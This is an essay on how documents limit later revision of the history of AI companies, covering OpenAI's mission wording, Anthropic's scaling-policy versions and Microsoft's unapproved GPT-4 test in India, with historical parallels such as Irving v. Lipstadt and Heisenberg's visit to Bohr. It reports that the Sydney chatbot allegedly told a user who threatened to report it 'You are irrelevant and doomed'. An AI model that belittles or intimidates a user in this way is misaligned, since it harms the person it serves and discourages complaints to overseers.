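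The deletion of "safely" is weak evidence that OpenAI cared less about safety. The company had used much the same short mission statement in public since at least 2019, so it may have just updated its tax filing to match. Elsewhere in the same filing, it still wrote of building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The deletion of the phrase about financial return is more telling, because OpenAI could hardly keep calling itself unconstrained by a need for such a return when its restructured business had shareholders who expected one.

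The tax return covers 2024, and Willison lists the change to OpenAI's stated mission under that year, but Altman's signature is dated November 17, 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring. A historian who mistook the tax year for the date of writing would conclude that OpenAI had changed its stated mission before its structure.

The wording of the mission can also affect decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before they let the restructuring go ahead. The most important, in the group's view, is that directors of the new corporation may consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. The word "safely" would have made it easier for directors to argue for safety under this rule, though they could still argue that AI which harms people does not benefit all of humanity.

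### How people catch edits, and what they miss

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages. If a copy from March 1 contains a sentence and one from March 20 does not, the site's owner removed the sentence between those dates. Comparing copies fails if the archive made none while the old wording was online, and owners can ask the archive to exclude their sites. The method is most reliable for well-known pages that the archive copies often.

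A *redline* marks every difference between two versions of a text. Anthropic publishes redlines for four of its policy updates, but not for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the policy most. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but comparing the texts turns up changes that summaries leave out. In 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to publish any new version of the policy before the changes took effect. In version 3.0 it promised to do so "prior to or on" the effective date, and it did not mention this change in its announcement. The practical difference is small, but the rule is meant to give readers notice of changes.

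Willison turned OpenAI's tax returns into a similar record, using a tool programmers use to track changes to code. He discloses that he made up the dates of the entries to fit the tax years, so historians should cite the returns and use his version as a guide to them.

Policy summaries save readers time but can become outdated. In June 2026, AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still described the October 2024 version, although Anthropic had published six later versions. It also listed the date the policy was "enacted", which makes a voluntary document sound like a law. The policy tracker ConductAtlas correctly points out that OpenAI's 20% pledge doesn't specify how to measure compute, over what period, or how anyone could verify it. Someone reading only the text can find such gaps but can't find out how many chips the team received.

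In June 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs published *The OpenAI Files*, a long collection of concerns about the company. According to Fortune, it draws on legal documents, news coverage and insiders' accounts. Such collections are useful for finding sources, but repeating a claim does not add evidence for it.

Trackers are most likely to miss a promise that a company weakens without changing its wording. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with another project, and to help it, if that project came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely. According to Tech Brew's summary of *The New Yorker*'s investigation, Dario Amodei's main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019 was to keep this clause. As the deal was closing, he found that Microsoft had obtained the power to veto any merger with such a project. The charter's wording stayed the same, so checking it for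 edits would not have revealed the veto.

### What a version history settles

A complete set of dated versions of a policy shows what a company published and when, usually to within days. It is enough to refute the claims that Anthropic never promised to pause and that it changed the policy secretly in February 2026, and to correct Fortune's error about the word "safely".

Documents cannot show what staff and investors heard in private. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2022, before the scaling policy existed, may have relied on a conversation that nobody recorded. How binding a promise was depends partly on who could change it and whether anyone outside could enforce it, which documents can show, and partly on what the company would have done when the promise became hard to keep, which they cannot. Anthropic gave up its promise before events could test it, and wrote in February 2026 that it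 had not yet had to choose between pausing alone and letting less careful rivals overtake it.

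## How far documents limit later revision

Two people can accept every word of Anthropic's published policies and still disagree about whether the company betrayed its supporters. Their disagreement is an instance of a general argument about what documents can do:

1. Documents fix some words, dates and acts.
2. An acceptable account has to fit what the documents fix.
3. Several conflicting accounts can fit the same documents.
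4. Documents therefore rule out some accounts without choosing among the rest.

Each step faces a serious objection, and the argument needs some repairs to survive them.

### What a document fixes

A document proves that somebody produced it, but not that its contents are accurate. If Ronan Farrow is right that the minutes recorded an OpenAI director's opposition as an abstention, they are authentic but inaccurate. Similarly, Sam Altman's signature on the exit papers doesn't prove that he read them.

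Even the wording of a document can differ between copies. In October 2023 Microsoft (2023) described its safety policies for the British government and mentioned OpenAI's "Risk-Informed Development Policy". The unofficial copy in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) has "Responsible Development Policy" instead. AGORA collected its text a year later, so Microsoft may have published two versions or edited one. The difference is minor, but a historian who wants to know what OpenAI called its policy that month would need to find out which wording came first.

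A harder objection is that naming an act interprets it. In 2022, Microsoft gave users in India access to a chatbot. Whether the company broke a rule depends partly on whether this was a test, a release or a deployment, and no one could determine which from the computer logs without defining those terms.

Documents limit later revision of only a narrow set of facts. They establish that certain words existed by a certain date, and they can also establish that an act took place if it left traces in several records made for different purposes. Nobody can plausibly deny that OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, because the company announced the release and thousands of people downloaded the model.

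### Explaining a document away

A determined historian can defend almost any account by disputing the evidence against it. If a letter contradicts the account, the historian can say that it is a forgery, that its author was mistaken, or that a word meant something else at the time. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued similarly that a failed scientific prediction shows that something is wrong with the theory or with the assumptions behind the test, but not which.

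Sometimes a writer is right to set a document aside. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* published what it took to be Hitler's diaries, and laboratory tests soon found materials in them that manufacturers had not used until after the war. Historians who had refused to fit their accounts to the diaries were right. The second step must therefore allow a writer to set a document aside, but only for a reason he would also accept if the document supported his account.

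The libel case *Irving v. Lipstadt* (2000) tested a writer against that standard in unusual detail. David Irving, an English author of books on the Second World War, sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, because she had called him a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence. Under English law, the defendants had to prove that what she wrote was substantially true. They hired the Cambridge historian Richard Evans, who spent about two years with his assistants tracing Irving's claims back to the sources he cited.

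One of those sources was a telephone log kept by Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. On November 30, 1941, Himmler noted a call about a "Jew transport from Berlin", followed by "No liquidation". Irving had presented this as proof that Hitler forbade the killing of the Jews. The note concerned one trainload, whom the SS had shot that morning, and it did not attribute the instruction to Hitler. Irving also read an entry from the following day as an order for Jews to stay where they were. The word he took for *Juden* (Jews) was *haben* (have), and the entry was about SS administrators.

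Anyone can misread handwriting, but the mistakes that the judge, Charles Gray, examined all tended to exonerate Hitler, and that pattern persuaded him. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or harm Hitler's reputation, ten in a row would all help it about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). This calculation overstates the case somewhat, since the defence chose which passages to put before the court. But Irving knew the documents well, and some of his errors were hard to make innocently. Gray found that Irving had "persistently and deliberately misrepresented and manipulated historical evidence".

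Gray was judging how a writer had treated evidence, and he also wrote that it was not his job to decide what had happened under the Nazis. The case shows that people can establish falsification, and even intent, without agreeing on a complete history of the period.

Gray's finding about Irving also shows how much evidence such an accusation needs. The Next Web misquoted Greg Brockman's journal when it reported that he had called OpenAI's mission a lie, and Fortune was wrong about how long the word "safely" had been in OpenAI's tax returns. Each is a single error, and to make the same accusation against a writer on AI, a critic would have to trace many claims to their sources and show that the errors favoured one side.

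### How many accounts remain

In the 1960s, prosecutors in Hamburg questioned former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit that had shot thousands of Jews in occupied Poland. Christopher Browning used the interrogations in *Ordinary Men* (1992) to argue that most of the men killed out of conformity, deference to authority and a wish not to leave the shooting to their comrades. Daniel Goldhagen used the same interrogations in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) to argue that they killed because they hated Jews and thought killing them was right. The two historians agreed on what the battalion did but disagreed on why, partly because Goldhagen discounted the men's self-excusing statements unless other evidence supported them, while Browning thought some were credible.

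The philosopher Larry Laudan pointed out a weakness in arguments of this kind, which is that two theories can both be consistent with the evidence without being equally well supported by it. Suppose a historian finds an email that is three times as likely to exist if Microsoft's managers knowingly skipped a safety review as if they overlooked it. Both accounts fit the email, but it supports the first more strongly. A reader who had thought the two equally likely should put the odds at three to one in favour of a knowing decision. A reader who had started at one to six should move to one to two, and so would still think an oversight more likely.

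Two more independent documents of the same strength would bring the first reader to odds of 27 to 1 and the second to 4.5 to 1, so both would favour the same account. Conflicting accounts can therefore be reasonable while there is little evidence and stop being reasonable as more accumulates.

Aviezer Tucker built a philosophy of history on this process in *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), where he argued that historians work mainly by explaining why their sources resemble each other. They first ask whether the resemblance is more likely to come from a common origin than from coincidence. They then ask what the origin was, since two letters may agree because both writers saw a battle or because one copied the other. They try to work out what the event was like only after answering these questions. Scholars of ancient texts reason the same way. If two manuscripts share an odd copying mistake,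 the scribes probably worked from the same earlier copy.

Tucker thought this explains why historians with very different politics and nationalities agree about so much. If they are free to disagree and don't, the best explanation is usually that they reached the same answer from the evidence. He accepted that on other questions the evidence fits several answers, and that historians then divide into schools.

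His test is hard for histories of AI companies to meet. Only a few writers have investigated OpenAI closely, and most of them are American journalists with overlapping sources. Their shared conclusions would be better supported if a historian who distrusted OpenAI's critics reached them too, working mainly from the company's own files.

### Whether facts can rule out a plot

Documents can rule out false statements, but they can less clearly rule out a plot, the kind of story a writer makes of the facts. Hayden White, who had argued in *Metahistory* that the choice of plot is ultimately aesthetic or moral, faced this problem in its most serious form at a 1990 conference on the Holocaust in Los Angeles. Saul Friedländer, an Israeli historian whose parents were murdered at Auschwitz, edited the resulting volume, *Probing the Limits of Representation* (1992).

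In his chapter, White conceded that some plots were unacceptable. If a writer told the history of the Third Reich as a comedy or a pastoral and meant it literally, White thought readers would be justified in using the facts to dismiss it. He made an exception for writers who use an unsuitable form ironically. His example was *Maus*, Art Spiegelman's comic book about his father's survival, which draws Jews as mice and Germans as cats.

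The concession satisfied few of White's critics. Martin Jay thought White, anxious not to help Holocaust deniers, had undercut the strongest part of his own theory. Carlo Ginzburg thought the theory itself was dangerous. He cited an earlier essay in which White seemed to tie the truth of an interpretation to its political effectiveness, which would make a false interpretation true if it succeeded politically. Ginzburg replied that even a single survivor's testimony gives some access to what happened.

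Friedländer asked on what grounds White could have rejected the happy stories that Nazi historians would have written about the war if the Nazis had won. Those historians could have acknowledged the murders and counted them as part of the happy ending, without falsifying anything.

White had no good answer, because the facts rule out such a comedy only for people who already regard the murders as evil. That judgement is extremely secure, but it is a moral one and does not come from the documents. Perry Anderson's chapter in the same book suggests a sensible way to divide the problem. He argued that evidence sets absolute limits on what anyone can say happened and also rules out some plots, but that a permissible plot settles very little about particular facts. A historian may write the German army's collapse in East Prussia as a tragedy, for example, but must still get each claim about the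 fighting right.

The fourth step is therefore incomplete, because documents alone can rule out false statements but not a plot. To rule out a plot, a critic also needs a value that the reader shares. Disputes over AI companies are far less grave than the Holocaust, and shared values are much harder to find in them. Two readers can agree on every event of those five days, yet one who cares most about OpenAI's survival can accept Altman's return as a happy ending, while one who cares most about the board's independence will see a defeat.

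### Heisenberg's visit to Bohr

In September 1941 Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's nuclear research, travelled to occupied Copenhagen and spoke privately with his old mentor, Niels Bohr. Nobody made a record of the conversation. In *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, published in German in 1956, the journalist Robert Jungk portrayed the German physicists as men whose consciences had kept them from building a bomb. Heisenberg wrote to Jungk that he had tried to discuss with Bohr whether physicists should work on such weapons at all, and that Bohr had apparently been too shocked to understand him. Jungk printed part of the letter in later editions.

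The physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who had investigated the German nuclear programme for the US Army, argued in 1947 that it failed because of scientific mistakes and bad organisation. But Bohr said nothing in public, and many readers accepted the story of moral resistance.

Bohr had been drafting replies since about 1957. He never sent them, and after he died in 1962 his family planned to keep them closed until 2012. Michael Frayn's play *Copenhagen* (1998) drew so much interest to the meeting that the Niels Bohr Archive released eleven documents early, in February 2002. In the best-known draft, Bohr told Heisenberg that he remembered every word of their talks. He recalled Heisenberg saying that Germany would win, and wrote that he had come away with the firm impression that "under your leadership, everything was being done in Germany to develop atomic weapons". In another draft he wrote that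 he had heard no hint of German scientists trying to prevent this.

The drafts ruled out the claim that Bohr had privately agreed with Heisenberg's account or forgotten the meeting. They also made it very hard to argue that Heisenberg had clearly proposed a joint refusal to build the bomb, since Bohr, the only other person there, had understood nearly the opposite.

Bohr's drafts about his conversation with Heisenberg settled less than many newspapers suggested at the time. They are testimony as well as documents, because Bohr began writing them about sixteen years after the conversation, in reaction to a book that annoyed him. The two men even disagreed about where they had talked, with Bohr remembering his office and Heisenberg a walk. Bohr's impression also could not establish what Heisenberg had intended. Heisenberg may have come to warn Bohr, to find out what the Allies were doing, to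 persuade Bohr to cooperate with the German authorities, or for several of these reasons at once.

Heisenberg's family later published a letter he wrote to his wife during that week in Copenhagen. That timing makes it a better source for dates, and it shows that he visited Bohr more than once. He did not mention a bomb in it, but the omission is weak evidence because he had to expect the censor to open his post.

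### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India raises the same difficulties on a smaller scale, though most of the witnesses are still alive. On November 23, 2022, a user called Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named Sydney. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those that American users received the following February. Mollman calls Gupta "he" and Semafor calls Gupta "she", so at least one of them probably had not spoken to Gupta.

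The post establishes the date of a complaint, which was enough to refute a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services. He wrote in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The post does not show that he knew about the complaint when he made the claim. A customer service representative had answered another complaint by asking whether it concerned Bing, which suggests that nobody had told the support staff about the test.

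In February 2023, Microsoft said that it had begun testing in India with "earlier models", but this statement covered only the start of the testing. That October, Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. It said that models above certain capability thresholds would go to the board "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment", and that the companies had "exercised this review process" for several models, including GPT-4.

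That may be true, but it leaves out when GPT-4 went through the review. The October document also describes extensive attempts to break Bing's chatbot before its "limited release preview", which began in February 2023, and presents the gradual release as a way of managing risk. A reader of that description would have no reason to suspect that people in India had been using an early GPT-4 months before the preview began.

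### Dating Microsoft's confirmation

On June 4, 2024, *The New York Times* published the concerns of a group of current and former OpenAI employees. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said some staff believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called this his only specific complaint in the article and noted that Microsoft denied it. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw issued the denial, telling the *Times* that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4.

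Microsoft then reversed itself, but reports disagree about when. Madhyamam writes that the company confirmed the use of GPT-4 after *The New Yorker* published its investigation on April 7, 2026. But in a letter to Altman dated August 8, 2024, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) had already described Microsoft as "reversing course" after its first denial. They also asked whether OpenAI had changed its review process since "Microsoft's admission" that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for safety approval.

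The letter already mentioned Microsoft's admission in 2024, so Microsoft must have first confirmed the test between June 4 and August 8 of that year, rather than in 2026. The letter cites only the *Times* article of June 4 for both the denial and the reversal, so the newspaper may have updated that article, and the confirmation may have come early in the period. Microsoft could have repeated the confirmation in 2026. *The New Yorker* may also have recounted the denial and the confirmation together, and someone summarising it quickly could have mistaken them for new events.

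The wrong date could help later historians. If other articles repeat it, their writers probably relied on the same summary, just as scribes who repeat the same mistake probably copied the same manuscript.

The date also affects how people judge Microsoft. The company corrected its false denial within about nine weeks at most. If it had confirmed the test only in 2026, the denial would have stood for almost two years, and Microsoft would have admitted the truth only when a magazine had internal documents. Even nine weeks is poor for a company that had its own records of the test, but Shaw could have been repeating what he had been told. Microsoft's internal messages from June 2024 would show whether anyone who knew the truth approved his answer.

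### What the confirmation ruled out

Since the summer of 2024, nobody can responsibly write that the Indian test did not use GPT-4 or that the safety board had already approved the model. Microsoft had strong reason not to admit that the test used GPT-4 without the board's prior approval, and Kokotajlo's information came from inside a different company, so the two sources are reasonably independent. The February 2023 statement about earlier models can still be true.

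The confirmation doesn't establish that Gupta was talking to GPT-4, because Microsoft used several versions of Sydney over two years and could have shown different models to different people. Many writers have linked the complaint to the confirmation, and they may be right, but only a log of which model answered Gupta would establish the link.

Who at OpenAI knew about the test is also uncertain. *The New Yorker* reports that Tasha McCauley heard of it from an employee, not from Altman. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which follows *The Wall Street Journal*, gives the same account without naming her. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt from Keach Hagey's book that the *Journal* printed, says more bluntly that he "failed to tell" the board. These reports agree closely, but all of them may go back to McCauley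 or the employee who told her. Neither could have known directly what Altman knew, and if nobody had told him about the test by then, he was not concealing it.

According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI had advised against the test, but Microsoft had not disclosed it to OpenAI's leaders. Both can be true if the advice came from more junior staff. Or somebody may have merged two episodes, since Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* describes a warning about adding the unreleased GPT-4 to Bing in general, without referring specifically to India. A dated message from OpenAI to Microsoft would show which plan the warning was about.

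At least three accounts of Microsoft's motive fit everything known so far. Its managers may have knowingly skipped the board to get ahead of Google. They may have seen the test as a continuation of one running since 2020 and not realised that a new model required a new approval. Or they may have believed that a limited trial did not count as a "release". The rule as described in 2023 weakens the last account, because it also covered "downstream deployment". But that description dates from almost a year after the test, and the rules may have changed in between. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI what the threshold was, how the board made decisions and when else its products had bypassed safety procedures, and a full answer to the last question would help historians more than another interview.

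### Was the test wrong?

At the trial of *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model in the Indian test posed little risk. Her opinion deserves some weight because Elon Musk's lawyers had called her and it did not help their case. But she was speaking more than three years after the test, when she knew that GPT-4 had caused no catastrophe. A risk assessment from November 2022 would be better evidence of how dangerous the model seemed at the time.

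Even if she is right, people can disagree about whether Microsoft did wrong. One defence is that companies find some problems only by letting the public use a model. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, said of an alarming conversation in February 2023 that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". The Decoder gave a sympathetic version of this view, that AI can do the most good if companies develop it together with society. The argument would be more convincing if Microsoft had learned from the test. Gupta reported the problem in November, and American users met what looked like the same one in February.

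The opposing argument is that the review is a duty regardless of the result. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, said of GPT-4 Turbo that a board cannot accept a skipped review even if the model proves safe. His answer would apply equally to the Indian test. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, and Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about it to judge a board's responsibilities.

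Schizer is right if the purpose of a review is to find out whether a model is safe, since nobody knows that beforehand. Campbell's view is instead about how much harm Microsoft risked, which affects how seriously to take the lapse. Neither opinion gives a historian a way to compare a small risk to users in India, who had not agreed to it, with whatever Microsoft might have learned.

### A scale from acts to merit

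Claims about a contested decision differ in how easily later writers can revise them. The table runs from the hardest to the easiest.

| Kind of claim | Example | What supports it now | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India before the safety board approved it | Microsoft's confirmation and accounts from OpenAI staff | Records showing that the confirmation was mistaken |
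| Wording | Brockman wrote that if OpenAI became a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie" | His journal, which both sides accept | A fuller extract that alters the sense |
| Knowledge | Altman knew of the Indian test when he briefed directors in December 2022 | Reports that he did not mention it | A message to him from before the meeting, or evidence that he learned later |
| Motive | Anthropic kept its first Claude private in 2022 to avoid speeding up a race | Its own explanation from March 2023 | Minutes or messages from 2022 giving another reason |
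| Merit | OpenAI was right to withhold the full GPT-2 | Arguments about risk and openness | A different view of how much caution is worth |

Documents limit revision most when the question is what people did, because acts usually leave traces in several places. A quotation may depend on a single text, and people can misuse it by cutting the sentence short. To show that someone knew something, a historian needs evidence that the information reached that person by a particular time. Motives are harder still to establish, since someone who knows all the relevant facts can have several reasons for acting and may not be sure which one mattered. Judgements of merit depend on all these findings and on values.

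Documents usually establish what people said and did more firmly than why they did it, but there are exceptions. Nobody wrote down what was said in Heisenberg's Copenhagen conversation, so its wording is among the least certain things about it, although he was certainly in Copenhagen. In *Irving v. Lipstadt*, the judge established a motive more firmly than historians have established many acts, because he had a long series of similar decisions by Irving. Someone trying to establish Altman's intentions would likewise learn more from twenty of his statements to the board, each compared with what he had been told beforehand, than from any single one.

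Some revisions are better than others, even when a judgement is easy to revise. A writer who now defends the Indian test has to admit that it took place without approval, and a critic has to admit that nobody has shown serious harm from it. Both can change the judgement without new documents, but they cannot go back to Microsoft's denial.

### If historians had a recording of every meeting

British intelligence came close to giving historians such a record. From July 1945 it held ten German scientists, including Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and hid microphones in the rooms. When one of them wondered aloud whether there were microphones, Heisenberg laughed at the idea. The British government released the transcripts in 1992.

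On August 6, 1945, the prisoners heard that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that the Germans had failed because the physicists had not, on principle, wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn immediately said he did not believe that. The microphones had recorded Weizsäcker first trying the story of moral resistance, which he helped create, on his colleagues.

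Even this did not settle what Heisenberg had wanted. That night he greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed, and about a week later he gave a lecture with a far better estimate. Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg had understood the physics all along and had hidden it from his government. Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who published an annotated edition of the transcripts, concluded from the same remarks that Heisenberg had not worked the problem out properly until then. Bernstein's reading needs fewer assumptions, since it doesn't require Heisenberg to keep up a pretence among friends after the war in Europe was over.

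Historians would know much more if every meeting at OpenAI and Microsoft had been recorded. The recordings would show, word for word, what Altman told the directors about GPT-4, and probably whether anyone had told him about India. They would also preserve the tone of remarks that now survive only in text or memory. They might not capture a decision to skip the safety board, because people can skip it by never putting the question on an agenda. People who know they are being recorded also choose their words for later listeners, and some would give their real reasons only in unrecorded conversations.

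No recording could show what would have happened if the board had reviewed the model first. The board might have approved the test in an afternoon, or it might have found the behaviour that Gupta reported and delayed Bing's launch by months. Microsoft's defenders and critics would have to guess which, even if they had the same recordings.

A historian would also have too many recordings to hear. If each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees in 2023 spent ten hours a week in meetings, with five people in a typical meeting, the company would have produced about 74,000 hours of recordings in a 48-week year. A historian listening for forty hours a week would need nearly forty years to hear them all. She would have to choose among them based on what she already thought the story was about. Like the account kept by Arthur Danto's Ideal Chronicler, the recordings would also lack any description of a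 meeting that depends on knowing what came of it.
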